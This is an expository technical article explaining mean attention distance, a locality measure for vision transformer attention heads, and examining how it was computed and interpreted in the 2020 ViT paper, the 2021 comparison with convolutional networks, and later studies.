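# Mean attention distance as a measure of locality in vision transformer heads

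## How mean attention distance is calculated

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image by cutting it into square patches and moving information between them with attention heads. A mid-sized model has 144 heads. A head's mean attention distance is the average distance, in the image, between a patch and the patches that supply it with information, weighted by how much each one supplies. Researchers call a head local if this distance is small and global if it is large.

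*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced mean attention distance along with the vision transformer, as a way to compare it with convolutional networks, the older standard design for computer vision. In a convolutional network, every unit in an early layer takes its input from a small fixed window of the image. In a vision transformer, any patch can draw on any other patch in the very first layer, so the design alone doesn't show whether a trained network works locally, and researchers have to measure it. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) sorted the 384 heads of a video transformer by this kind of distance to compare the half that attends nearby with the half that attends far away.

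### From patches to attention weights

An image of 224 × 224 pixels, for example, splits into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. The network flattens each patch's pixel values into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, which gives one vector per patch, called its token. The network then adds a learned vector for the patch's position to each token, because the token has no other information about where the patch came from.

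The network adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, and it has no position in the grid. The network classifies the image from the class token's final state.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the mid-sized model, ViT-Base, and 24 in ViT-Large). Each layer does two things to the tokens $z$:

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

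LN rescales the numbers in each token to a standard range. MSA is the attention step. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" are residual connections, which add each step's output to the token's earlier state. *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2021) points out that positions interact only through attention, which is why the study of locality in these networks starts there.

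Several heads run side by side inside an attention step, 12 per layer in ViT-Base and 16 in ViT-Large. Each head has its own learned matrices, and with them it turns every token into three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ by taking their dot product, and turns the results into shares with the softmax function:

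$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors (64 in ViT-Base), and dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing with that dimension. $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The weights are positive, and for each $i$ they sum to 1. The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of all value vectors, weighted by $A_{ij}$, or $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The layer then concatenates the outputs of all its heads and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection, which brings it back to the size of a token so that the residual connection can add it in.

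"Attending" is the name for this arithmetic. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so in every head, every patch attends to every other patch at least a little. A list of the patches that a head attends to would therefore include all of them. A weighted average avoids this problem by counting each patch in proportion to its weight.

### The formula

Number the patches from 1 to $N$. Let $r_i$ be the grid position of patch $i$ (its row and column), and let $p$ be the side of a patch in pixels. For one head and one image, the mean attention distance is

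$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij} \cdot p \cdot \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert$$

The double bars mean straight-line distance. A patch is at distance 0 from itself, $p$ from the patch to its right, and $\sqrt{2}\,p$ from its diagonal neighbour. Both sums exclude the class token because it has no position.

The full procedure takes three averages. For a single query patch $i$, the inner sum runs over the keys and gives the expected distance to a patch picked at random with the attention weights as probabilities. The outer sum, with the $1/N$, averages over queries, counting each equally regardless of its position. The last average is over images, because a head's attention depends on image content. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 128 images, while Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues used 5,000 in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021).

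Because $D$ is a weighted sum of the $A_{ij}$, the order of these averages doesn't affect the result. One can average the attention matrices over all images first and then multiply by distance, as long as every image has the same grid and any rescaling of the weights happens separately for each image before averaging. $D$ therefore depends only on the head's average attention pattern, so a head that attends to the same distant corner in every image can have the same $D$ as one that attends to a different distant target each time.

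Mean attention distance also discards direction, because the formula uses only how far away each patch is. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) found heads in every model they examined that attend to a position at a fixed offset, such as directly above or to the left. Away from the image's edge, a head that puts all its weight on the left-hand neighbour has a distance of exactly one patch, and so does a head that splits its weight evenly between the four direct neighbours. Walmer and colleagues argue that a symmetrical pattern can detect that a feature is nearby, but only a one-sided pattern can detect which side it is on.

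$D$ depends on the head only through its attention weights. It doesn't include the lengths of the value vectors, so it doesn't measure how much an attended patch contributes to the head's output.

### Ways of displaying it

A model yields one number per head, so ViT-Large gives 384 numbers, and how an author plots them affects what a reader can see.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted one dot per head, with the layer on the horizontal axis and the distance on the vertical. Each layer appears as a column of 16 dots, which shows the spread within it. Raghu and colleagues instead sorted the heads of a layer from shortest to longest distance and joined them into a curve, for the two lowest and two highest layers only. A curve that starts near zero and climbs indicates a layer with both local and global heads, and a flat high curve indicates a layer with only global heads. Sorting loses no information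 about the layer, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary, but the leftmost point in one layer has no special connection with the leftmost point in the next. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), a study of transformers whose patches are single pixels, also uses sorted curves, for the first, middle and last four layers. It also plots a companion measure, the mean attention offset, which it takes from Walmer and colleagues.

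In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) add two more ways to plot mean attention distance. One is a heat map with layers as rows, heads as columns and colour showing distance. The other is a scatter plot of distance against attention entropy, which measures how evenly a query spreads its weight.

Showing one average per layer is the riskiest display, because it can hide differences between heads. If six heads in a layer have a distance of 20 pixels and six have 180, their average is 100, the same as for twelve heads that all have a distance of 100. Heo and colleagues plot only these averages, and they leave out the final layer on the grounds that changes to the patch tokens there no longer affect the output. Walmer and colleagues print the averages beside the plot of all heads, which seems the right way to use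 them.

### The reference code

Most people probably calculate the measure with a copy of the same thirty-odd lines of Python, *Mean attention distance* (Raghu, 2022). The file's header credits Maithra Raghu of Google. Simon Kornblith, a co-author of the 2021 comparison of vision transformers with convolutional networks, posted it on GitHub.

The calculation uses two functions. The first builds a table of distances between all pairs of patches. It numbers the patches row by row from the top left, starting at 0, and finds the position of patch $i$ by dividing $i$ by the number of patches in a row. The whole part of the result is the row, and the remainder is the column. On a 14 × 14 grid, patch 30 is in row 2, column 2 (counting from 0). The function then multiplies the straight-line distance between each pair of positions by the patch size. The table depends only on the grid, so it is the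 same for all heads and all images.

The second function takes the attention weights as a four-dimensional array indexed by image, head, query and key. It applies the steps of the formula in order.

1. It reads off the number of patches from the last dimension and takes the square root to get the length of a row. If the number isn't a perfect square, the function stops with an error.
2. It builds the distance table and reshapes it so that the same table lines up with every image and every head.
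3. It multiplies each attention weight by the matching distance.
4. It sums over the last dimension, the keys, which leaves one average distance per query.
5. It takes the mean over the queries, which leaves one number per head per image.

Whoever calls the function has to remove the class token and do any averaging over images. If the class token is left in, the array has 197 tokens, which is not a perfect square, and the check in the first step fails. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), part of the documentation for the neural network library Keras, contains a nearly identical function that removes the class token itself. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul thank Kornblith for the code. Their demonstration plots the dots for a single photograph of a toucan, and they repeated the calculation over 1,000 images to compare models.

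### A grid of nine patches

A 3 × 3 grid is small enough to calculate mean attention distance by hand. Each patch has a side length of 1, so all distances are in patches.

Mean attention distance is lowest, at $D = 0$, when every patch attends only to itself. It is highest on this grid when every patch puts all its weight on the patch farthest from it. The distance is then $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ for each of the four corner patches, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ for each of the four edge patches and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the centre patch. Averaging over all nine patches gives a maximum of $D \approx 2.41$.

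If every patch attends equally to all nine patches, itself included, each weight is 1/9. The centre patch is at distance 0 from itself, 1 from four patches and $\sqrt{2}$ from the other four. These distances add up to $4 + 4\sqrt{2} \approx 9.66$, so its mean attention distance is $9.66/9 \approx 1.07$. The same calculation applies to the other positions.

| Query patch | How many | Distances to the nine patches | Sum | Average |
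|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 0; 1 four times; √2 four times | 9.66 | 1.07 |
| Middle of an edge | 4 | 0; 1 three times; √2 twice; 2 once; √5 twice | 12.30 | 1.37 |
| Corner | 4 | 0; 1 twice; √2 once; 2 twice; √5 twice; √8 once | 14.71 | 1.63 |

The average over all nine queries is $(1.07 + 4 \times 1.37 + 4 \times 1.63)/9 \approx 1.45$. This is the uniform baseline for the 3 × 3 grid, the mean attention distance of a head that gives every patch equal weight.

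In all three rows, the query spreads its attention evenly, but the mean distance for the corner is 1.5 times that for the centre because more of the image is far from a corner. The distance that corresponds to even attention therefore depends on the query, and the value of 1.45 applies only to the average over the whole grid. A mean distance computed for a subset of queries, such as the patches on an object, should be compared with a baseline for those same queries, since objects tend to be near the middle of photographs.

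### The uniform baseline on a real grid

The same sum works for any grid, but it is tedious to do by hand for 196 patches. On a fine grid, the mean distance under uniform attention is close to the average distance between two random points in a square, which has a known exact value. MathWorks' *How Far Apart Are Two Random Points in a Square?* (2017) derives it.

Let the square have side 1. The horizontal gap $u$ between two random points is more often small than large, and its density is $2(1-u)$. The same goes for the vertical gap $v$. The two gaps are independent, so the average distance is

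$$\delta = 4 \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \sqrt{u^2 + v^2}\,(1-u)(1-v)\, du\, dv$$

In polar coordinates, with $u = r\cos\theta$ and $v = r\sin\theta$, the square root becomes simply $r$. The two halves of the square on either side of the diagonal contribute the same amount, so it is enough to do one half and double it:

$$\delta = 8 \int_0^{\pi/4} \!\! \int_0^{1/\cos\theta} r^2 (1 - r\cos\theta)(1 - r\sin\theta)\, dr\, d\theta$$

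The inner integral is over a polynomial in $r$ and gives $\frac{1}{12\cos^3\theta} - \frac{\sin\theta}{20\cos^4\theta}$. Integrating that over $\theta$ and multiplying by 8 leaves

$$\delta = \frac{2 + \sqrt{2} + 5\ln(1+\sqrt{2})}{15} \approx 0.5214$$

MathWorld's *Square Line Picking* lists the same constant, along with the variance of the distance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25. (The distances that go into a uniform head's average are all over the place, in other words.)

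For an image 224 pixels wide, 0.5214 of the side is 116.8 pixels. The exact mean over the 14 × 14 grid is slightly lower, 116.5 pixels or 7.28 patches, because the grid has a finite number of positions and the mean includes each patch's distance of 0 to itself. This difference is too small to matter here, but it does matter on the 3 × 3 grid, where 0.5214 of the side would be 1.56 patches and the exact mean is 1.45.

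A patch's position matters more on the large grid than on the small one. The average distance from the centre of a unit square to a random point in it is $(\sqrt{2} + \ln(1+\sqrt{2}))/6 \approx 0.383$, a constant that appears in *Errata and Addenda to Mathematical Constants* (2020). The average from a corner is exactly double, because the centre is the corner of four squares with half the side length. On the 14 × 14 grid, summing over the patches gives an average distance of 86 pixels from one of the four central patches and 161 from a corner patch.

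Papers calculate the distance differently, so the uniform baseline varies too. Heo and colleagues, for example, add the horizontal and vertical gaps ("city-block" distance), which gives larger values than straight-line distance. Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide by the longest distance on the grid, between opposite corner patches. The table gives the uniform baseline under each convention for a 14 × 14 grid of 16-pixel patches.

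| Unit | Uniform baseline | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 116.5 | Raghu and colleagues |
| Patches | 7.28 | *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) |
| Fraction of the image side | 0.520 | Walmer and colleagues |
| City-block distance, as a fraction of the side | 0.663 | Heo and colleagues |
| Fraction of the corner-to-corner distance | 0.396 | Santiago Toledo and Martínez |

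Even the third row is somewhat ambiguous. Walmer and colleagues place the token grid on a 1 × 1 square. If the square is the whole image, neighbouring patches are 1/14 apart and the baseline is 0.520. If the outermost tokens are on the square's border, neighbours are 1/13 apart and the baseline is 0.560.

### What a value near the baseline can mean

Heads with quite different attention patterns can all have a mean attention distance of 117 pixels on this grid, and all of them would usually be called global.

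If a head attends evenly to every token, its output for each patch is the plain average of all the value vectors. This average is the same for every patch, so the head adds an identical vector to all 196 patch tokens. It uses the whole image without selecting any part of it. A head can do this without learning anything. When the weights are still small and random, the dot products between queries and keys tend to be close to zero, so the softmax gives every token nearly the same share of attention.

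All the queries in a head might attend to the same patch, which is about as selective as attention can be. The head's mean attention distance is then the average distance from all patches to that one. This average rises from 86 pixels for a patch in the middle of the image to 161 for one in a corner, passing through 117 in between.

Each query might also mix near and far attention. Suppose a corner patch on the 3 × 3 grid gives 58% of its attention to the opposite corner, 42% to itself, and none to the other seven patches. Its average distance is 0.58 × 2.83, or about 1.64, almost the same as the 1.63 it would have if it attended evenly to all nine patches.

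*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) makes a related criticism, that a high distance can result from different patches each attending to a different faraway area, so that no representation of the whole image forms anywhere. The paper proposes an "attention diversity" metric instead, which takes the coordinates of the few patches with the highest weights for each query and measures how much these lists differ between queries. A low value means that all queries concentrate on the same region, so the metric can distinguish a shared target from scattered ones. It seems less suited to identifying a head that attends evenly, because when all weights are nearly equal, tiny differences determine which patches are selected.

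Entropy is more commonly used alongside mean attention distance, and it directly measures how evenly attention is spread. For one query it is $-\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$, which is 0 when all the weight is on one patch and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, only when all the weights are equal. Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide by $\ln N$ so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the corner patch with its 58/42 split has an entropy of 0.31, compared with 1 for even attention, although the distances are almost the same. An entropy close to 1 forces the distance to be close to the baseline, because only equal weights give an entropy of exactly 1, but entropy can still vary widely when the distance is close to the baseline.

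Santiago Toledo and Martínez describe uniform attention as giving an intermediate value, which works out at 0.418 on their grid of 8 × 8 patches. They trained a small model on the image collection CIFAR-100 with only minimal alterations to the training images. Its heads range from 0.316 to 0.588, and they characterise them as global and diffuse. But these values fall on both sides of the uniform baseline. The head at 0.588 attends much farther away than uniform attention would, so it must favour distant patches in some way, which the word "diffuse" doesn't convey. The head at 0.316 reaches about three quarters as far as uniform attention, a mild preference for nearby patches.

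Yang and colleagues rank the heads against each other, so they don't need to choose a cut-off. Their "local half" is the half of the model's heads with the shorter distances. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the "global half" lies above, below or at the uniform baseline.

Low values are much easier to interpret. Every patch other than the query itself is at least one patch away, so a head with a mean distance of, say, 0.3 patches must on average put at least 70% of its weight on the query's own position. The most local head that Santiago Toledo and Martínez report, from a model trained on heavily altered images, has a value of 0.008 on their scale, or 0.08 patches. On average, more than 90% of that head's attention between patches therefore stays on the query's own patch.

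## The first measurement, in the 2020 Vision Transformer paper

Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the vision transformer very little built-in knowledge about images. Its position vectors start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from its training images. This takes a lot of images. Models trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. They overtook the convolutional networks only when trained on much larger collections, of up to 300 million images.

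Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance to find out how much a trained vision transformer uses its ability to attend across the whole image. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network has learned to work locally in its early layers, much as a convolutional network does.

### Heads that work like convolutions

Earlier work gave some reason to expect local heads. In *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved that an attention layer with enough heads can exactly reproduce a convolutional layer. A 3 × 3 convolution applies a different learned matrix to a pixel and each of its eight neighbours, then sums the results. The proof uses one head for each of these nine positions. Each head puts all its attention on the pixel at one fixed shift, such as one pixel to the left, and the product of its value matrix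 and output projection equals the convolution's matrix for that shift.

To make a head attend at a chosen shift $\Delta$, Cordonnier and colleagues let the score that goes into the softmax depend only on the shift $\delta$ from query to key:

$$\text{score}(\delta) = -\alpha \lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2$$

The softmax turns these scores into a bell-shaped distribution of attention around $\Delta$. A larger $\alpha$ narrows it, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the weight at $\Delta$ approaches 1.

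The proof shows only that attention *can* work this way, so Cordonnier and colleagues also trained small models, with six attention layers of nine heads each, on the CIFAR-10 image collection. In one version, the scores followed the formula above, and each head learned its own $\Delta$ and $\alpha$. The heads in the first two layers settled close to the query pixel, while some in layers 3 to 6 moved farther out. In another version, closer to an ordinary transformer, the scores also depended on image content. Some heads in layers 2 and 3 still attended at fixed shifts, and others followed the content. This version was less accurate, at 87.1% compared with 93.8%, which Cordonnier and colleagues attributed to its being harder to train. *ConViT* (2021) used the same construction to initialize attention heads as convolutions.

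Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe this model as the closest to their own. But its attention scores include a term for the shift between two pixels, which makes a fixed-shift head easy to learn. The vision transformer has no such term, only one learned vector per position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that training makes these vectors more similar for patches that are close together or in the same row or column. A head can use that similarity to favour nearby patches, so a vision transformer can also have local heads, but training has to produce them from scratch.

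The weighted average also had a precedent in work on text. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) calculated how many tokens back each head of the language model GPT-2 attends on average, weighted by attention. They found that distances were longest in the deepest layers and differed greatly between heads, even within a layer.

### What the plot showed

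Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 128 images, each 224 pixels wide, to plot each head's mean attention distance as a dot. The distances vary widely in the lowest layers, where some heads attend to most of the image and others to small regions at or near the query. Distance increases with depth, and most heads in the second half of the network attend widely. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul later found that the smaller ViT-Base also has mixed distances in its early layers and longer ones in deeper layers.

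Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that distance increases with depth "for all heads", which is slightly odd because heads in different layers don't correspond to each other, so no individual head gets more global. The lower end of the column of dots rises from layer to layer until few short-range heads remain.

The paper prints no numbers for individual heads, but its descriptions can be roughly converted into pixels. The table gives the mean attention distance of a head that attends evenly to a square window of 16-pixel patches around the query, for queries far enough from the image edge to have a full window.

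| The head attends evenly to | Distance in pixels | Share of the uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Its own patch | 0 | 0% |
| 3 × 3 patches | 17 | 15% |
| 5 × 5 patches | 30 | 26% |
| 7 × 7 patches | 42 | 36% |
| The whole image (average over all queries) | 116.5 | 100% |

A head that attends to a small region near the query should therefore have a distance of around 30 pixels or less, and one that attends evenly to most of the image should have a distance near 116. The patch size hardly affects the baseline, because the distances are in pixels and the image is always 224 pixels wide. With 32-pixel patches, the baseline is 115.5.

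Dosovitskiy and colleagues take the wide-ranging heads in the lowest layers as evidence that the model uses its ability to integrate information globally. But an untrained head also has a distance near the baseline, so a trained head with a similar distance could have learned very little. The local heads are much better evidence of learning, since evenly spread attention can't produce a distance of 10 or 20 pixels.

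An experiment by Cordonnier and colleagues supports this concern. In another version of their model, each head's region of attention could stretch into an ellipse, and some heads learned to attend evenly to all pixels or to a very thin stripe of them. When they removed 15 such heads out of 54, accuracy dropped a little, then returned to its earlier 93.4% after a few more epochs of training (passes through the training images). So heads that attend everywhere can be dispensable, at least in a small model that is trained further after their removal. Dosovitskiy and colleagues didn't report removing any heads, so their plot shows that some early heads have wide attention but not that the network relies on it.

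### Adding a convolutional network in front

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also measured attention distance in hybrid models, which run the image through a ResNet (a convolutional network) before the transformer. The ResNet turns the image into a coarser grid of feature vectors, each of which becomes one token. If the ResNet shrinks the image by a factor of 16, the grid is 14 × 14, the same as for 16-pixel patches.

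Highly local heads were less pronounced in the hybrids. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that these heads may serve a similar function to the early layers of a convolutional network, which would make them less necessary in a transformer that follows a ResNet.

The accuracy results fit this explanation. Hybrids did slightly better than plain vision transformers when the computing budget was small, but the advantage disappeared for larger models. After 14 passes through the largest training collection, ViT-Large with 16-pixel patches and its hybrid counterpart both reached 87.12% on ImageNet. This surprised Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who thought that convolutional processing might help at any size. The result is less surprising if a large enough transformer learns the local processing itself.

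However, a token in a hybrid contains information from a much larger area than a 16-pixel patch. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated that a unit at the end of a standard 50-layer ResNet can draw on a region 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. One of the two kinds of hybrid uses this ResNet unchanged. The other drops the last stage and lengthens the one before, and by the same arithmetic its units can still draw on a region more than 350 pixels wide. A hybrid's token still has a location, because the pixels near the centre of its region count for more, but neighbouring tokens share most of their input.

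The same distance therefore means different things in the two plots. A distance of 16 pixels connects two separate squares of the image in a plain vision transformer's first layer, but in a hybrid it connects two regions that overlap almost completely, so attending to a neighbour adds little new information. This agrees with Dosovitskiy and colleagues' explanation, but it also means the hybrid's longer distances don't show how much farther its heads reach in the original image.

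### Is it like a receptive field?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues call attention distance "analogous to receptive field size in CNNs" (convolutional neural networks). The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. Araujo and colleagues give a formula for its width. If layer $l$ has a window of width $k_l$ and moves it $s_l$ positions at a time, the receptive field after $L$ layers is

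$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

With 3 × 3 windows that move one position at a time, the receptive field is 3 positions wide after one layer, 5 after two and 25 after twelve.

The formula for the receptive field uses neither learned weights nor the image, so an engineer can calculate the receptive field before training starts. It is a hard limit, since changing a pixel outside it can't change the unit. Attention distance depends on what the head has learned and on the image, and it doesn't mark a limit, because the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. In the strict sense, every head in every layer of a vision transformer has the whole image as its receptive field. Attention distance is more similar to the *effective* receptive field, which takes into account how strongly each pixel affects a unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional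 Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that the effective receptive field fills only part of the theoretical one.

The comparison works best in the first layer, where each token contains only its own patch and its position, so the distance between two tokens is the distance between two pieces of the image. A head with a small distance draws on a small neighbourhood, as a unit in an early convolutional layer does. Santiago Toledo and Martínez still make the comparison in 2026, but only for heads whose attention is both close to the query and concentrated on a single neighbour.

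Attention distance and receptive field size behave differently with depth, because receptive fields accumulate over layers while attention distance is measured separately in each one. The construction from the 2019 proof could be used to rewrite a twelve-layer network of 3 × 3 convolutions as attention. Away from the edges, each layer would have one head with a distance of 0, four with a distance of 1 and four with a distance of 1.41. These distances would be the same in all twelve layers, while the receptive field would grow from 3 to 25. The rise in attention distance with depth that Dosovitskiy and colleagues found therefore differs from the growth of a receptive field, which happens even when each layer's reach stays constant.

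In the later layers of a vision transformer, a token may already contain information from the far side of the image, and a head with a mean attention distance of 0 can pass that information on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues accounted for this mixing in their maps of what the class token attends to by using attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, but they didn't apply it to the distances.

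Even in the first layer, receptive field size and attention distance are on different scales, because the first is a width and the second is closer to an average radius. A head that attends evenly to the whole image has an attention distance of about 117 pixels, but a receptive field 117 pixels wide would cover only about a quarter of the image.

### Details missing from the description

Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the calculation in one sentence of a caption, as the average distance between the query pixel and all other pixels, weighted by attention. They don't mention the class token, so someone repeating the measurement has to decide whether to rescale the remaining weights after removing it. Vig and Belinkov had met a similar problem in GPT-2, where an average of 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, apparently as a default when nothing else was relevant. They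 excluded that token and divided by the remaining weight. Santiago Toledo and Martínez also rescale, and they give the formula.

The word "pixel" is also a little ambiguous, because the model attends to patches. A head that attends only to its own patch has a distance of 0 if distances are measured between patch positions, as in Raghu's later code. If they are measured between individual pixels, its distance is about 8, the average distance between two random points in a 16-pixel square. The difference matters only for the most local heads, which stand out most in the plot.

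Dosovitskiy and colleagues also don't give the distance that uniform attention would produce, so readers can't tell from the description which heads attend farther than that. They don't report how much a head's distance varies between images, although they describe some heads in the low layers as having "consistently small" distances. For very local heads, the average is nearly enough to establish this, because distances can't be negative. A head that averages 5 pixels can have a distance of 100 pixels or more in at most 5% of images.

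The average is much more ambiguous for a head in the middle of the range. A value of 60 pixels could come from a head with a distance of 60 in every image, or from one with a distance of 20 in half of them and 100 in the rest. To address this, Vig and Belinkov also measured how far a head's attention on each sentence departs from its average pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1. A GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token regardless of the sentence's content scored 0.004. A similar score for the 2020 model would have helped to separate heads that attend at a fixed shift, like those in the 2019 proof, from heads that attend to particular content that happens to be nearby.

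## The 2021 comparison with convolutional networks

In 2021, Raghu and colleagues at Google, including Dosovitskiy, used mean attention distance to test whether vision transformers and ResNets classify images in the same way. They had noticed that ResNets need many more layers to form similar features. Counting every intermediate step as a layer, they found that roughly the lowest 60 layers of a ResNet-50 resembled the lowest 25 of ViT-B/32, the Base model with 32-pixel patches. One possible explanation was that a vision transformer gathers information from the whole image straight away, while a ResNet draws on larger areas only gradually.

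### Distances in the lowest and highest layers

Raghu and colleagues plotted sorted curves for the two lowest and two highest layers of models of several sizes, up to the 32-layer ViT-H/14, using 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. In models trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the highest layers had only global ones. This agrees with the 2020 plot.

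The plots cover only the two lowest and two highest layers of each model, leaving out 20 of the 24 layers in ViT-L/16 and 28 of the 32 in ViT-H/14, so they can't show whether distance rises steadily in between. Walmer and colleagues later plotted every layer of six Base models, each trained by a different method. In all six, the average distance started high, then dropped around layers 3 to 6. It rose again in the later layers of four, including the one trained on labelled images. The early drop is compatible with the 2021 results, although Walmer and colleagues present it as a contrast. A model with this drop could still have a mix of local and global heads in its two lowest layers and global heads in its two highest.

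### Large models trained only on ImageNet

Raghu and colleagues also plotted distances for models trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | Local heads in the lowest layers after training on JFT-300M | After training only on ImageNet | Accuracy with ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Yes | Yes | Similar |
| ViT-L/16 | Yes | No | Much lower |
| ViT-H/14 | Yes | No | Much lower |

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* suggests that processing local information early is important for strong performance. Local heads and high accuracy occurred together in the models it compared. This doesn't show that one caused the other, because the amount of data could have affected both, and no experiment changed locality alone.

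An experiment from earlier that year gives the finding some independent support. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) blocked attention in trained models between patches more than a set distance apart, but left attention to and from the class token open. Accuracy fell gradually as they tightened the limit. Blocking the same number of patch pairs at random reduced accuracy considerably more in most cases, so those models relied on nearby patches more than on others. The notable exception was a large model trained only on ImageNet. This result would be expected from a model without local heads, since nearby patches would have no special importance to it.

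But later work makes it hard to treat this as a general rule about large models and small datasets. Walmer and colleagues found heads that attend to a fixed neighbouring patch in all their models, even Large and Huge ones trained on ImageNet alone to reconstruct hidden patches. In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) used a different training recipe to bring a Huge model to 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet without any other images, 5.1 percentage points above the best earlier result for a Huge model trained on labels. They didn't measure attention distances, so we don't know whether their model had local heads, but their result shows that the shortage of images wasn't the only thing limiting the earlier models.

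Accuracy can also improve without local heads. Santiago Toledo and Martínez found that two ways of altering the training images each raised a small model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.5% to about 55%, but only one produced local heads. They trained each version once, so the numbers could shift with another run, but the attention distances of the most local heads differed by a factor of about twelve (0.021 and 0.254 on their scale).

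### Do local heads compute what a ResNet computes?

Two heads with different attention distances might still produce similar features. To test whether distance is related to the features a head produces, Raghu and colleagues compared heads from a vision transformer's first layer with the early layers of a ResNet.

Features are hard to compare across networks because the networks have different numbers of them, in no particular order, so there is no way to pair them up. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing which images have similar features in each network.

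1. Run the same $m$ images through both networks. Put one network's features in a matrix $X$, with a row for each image and a column for each feature, and the other's in a matrix $Y$.
2. Calculate $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$. These are both $m \times m$ tables, whatever the number of features. The entry for images $a$ and $b$ is the dot product of their two rows of features.
3. Centre both tables by shifting their entries so that every row and every column averages zero. Call the results $K'$ and $L'$.
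4. Multiply matching entries, add them up, and divide by the sizes of the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K'_{ab} L'_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} K'^{\,2}_{ab}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} L'^{\,2}_{ab}}}$$

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. If each network had only one feature, CKA would be the square of the correlation between the two features, so a correlation of 0.5 would give 0.25. Multiplying all of a network's features by the same number or reordering them doesn't change the score.

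According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA could also detect the similarity between corresponding layers of two networks that differed only in their random starting values, while several other measures could not.

Raghu and colleagues chose subsets of the first layer's heads, ranging from the most local to the most global, and calculated the CKA similarity between each subset's output and early ResNet layers. Similarity was highest for the most local heads and fell steadily as the subset's mean attention distance increased. They concluded that the global heads learn different features from those in the lower layers of a ResNet.

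This is decent evidence that attention distance is related to what a head computes, at least in the first layer, where the input tokens don't yet contain information from one another.

The comparison is weaker evidence that the global heads *learn* something different. Even an untrained head averages the whole image, which removes the local detail that early ResNet layers detect, so it should also have low similarity to those layers. Running the same comparison on untrained heads would help separate the effect of learning from that of averaging.

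The score for a subset also weights its heads unequally. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that CKA in its usual form is sensitive to unequal scaling and duplication of features. A head with larger outputs therefore counts for more, and a computation repeated in two heads counts twice.

### Why this isn't an ablation

Raghu and colleagues call the head-subset comparison an "interventional test", which seems too strong. The vision transformer runs normally, and the subsets only determine which columns go into $X$ afterwards. An ablation would remove some heads' output, or replace it with an average, and then measure the effect on later layers or on accuracy. The comparison shows which heads resemble a ResNet, but not how much the network uses each head.

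Similarity scores don't measure usefulness either. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures, describes an experiment that removed parts of a network's features. The remaining features were still highly similar to the originals by CKA after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. In another experiment it describes, researchers changed several layers to produce CKA scores they had chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the models' behavior.

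The experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues are closer to an ablation, because they changed the network's attention and measured its accuracy. In one, they removed all attention between patches from some layers of a ViT-B/16 trained on JFT-300M, so patches could exchange information only with the class token. Accuracy dropped considerably when they did this in the first layers, but only a little in the last ones.

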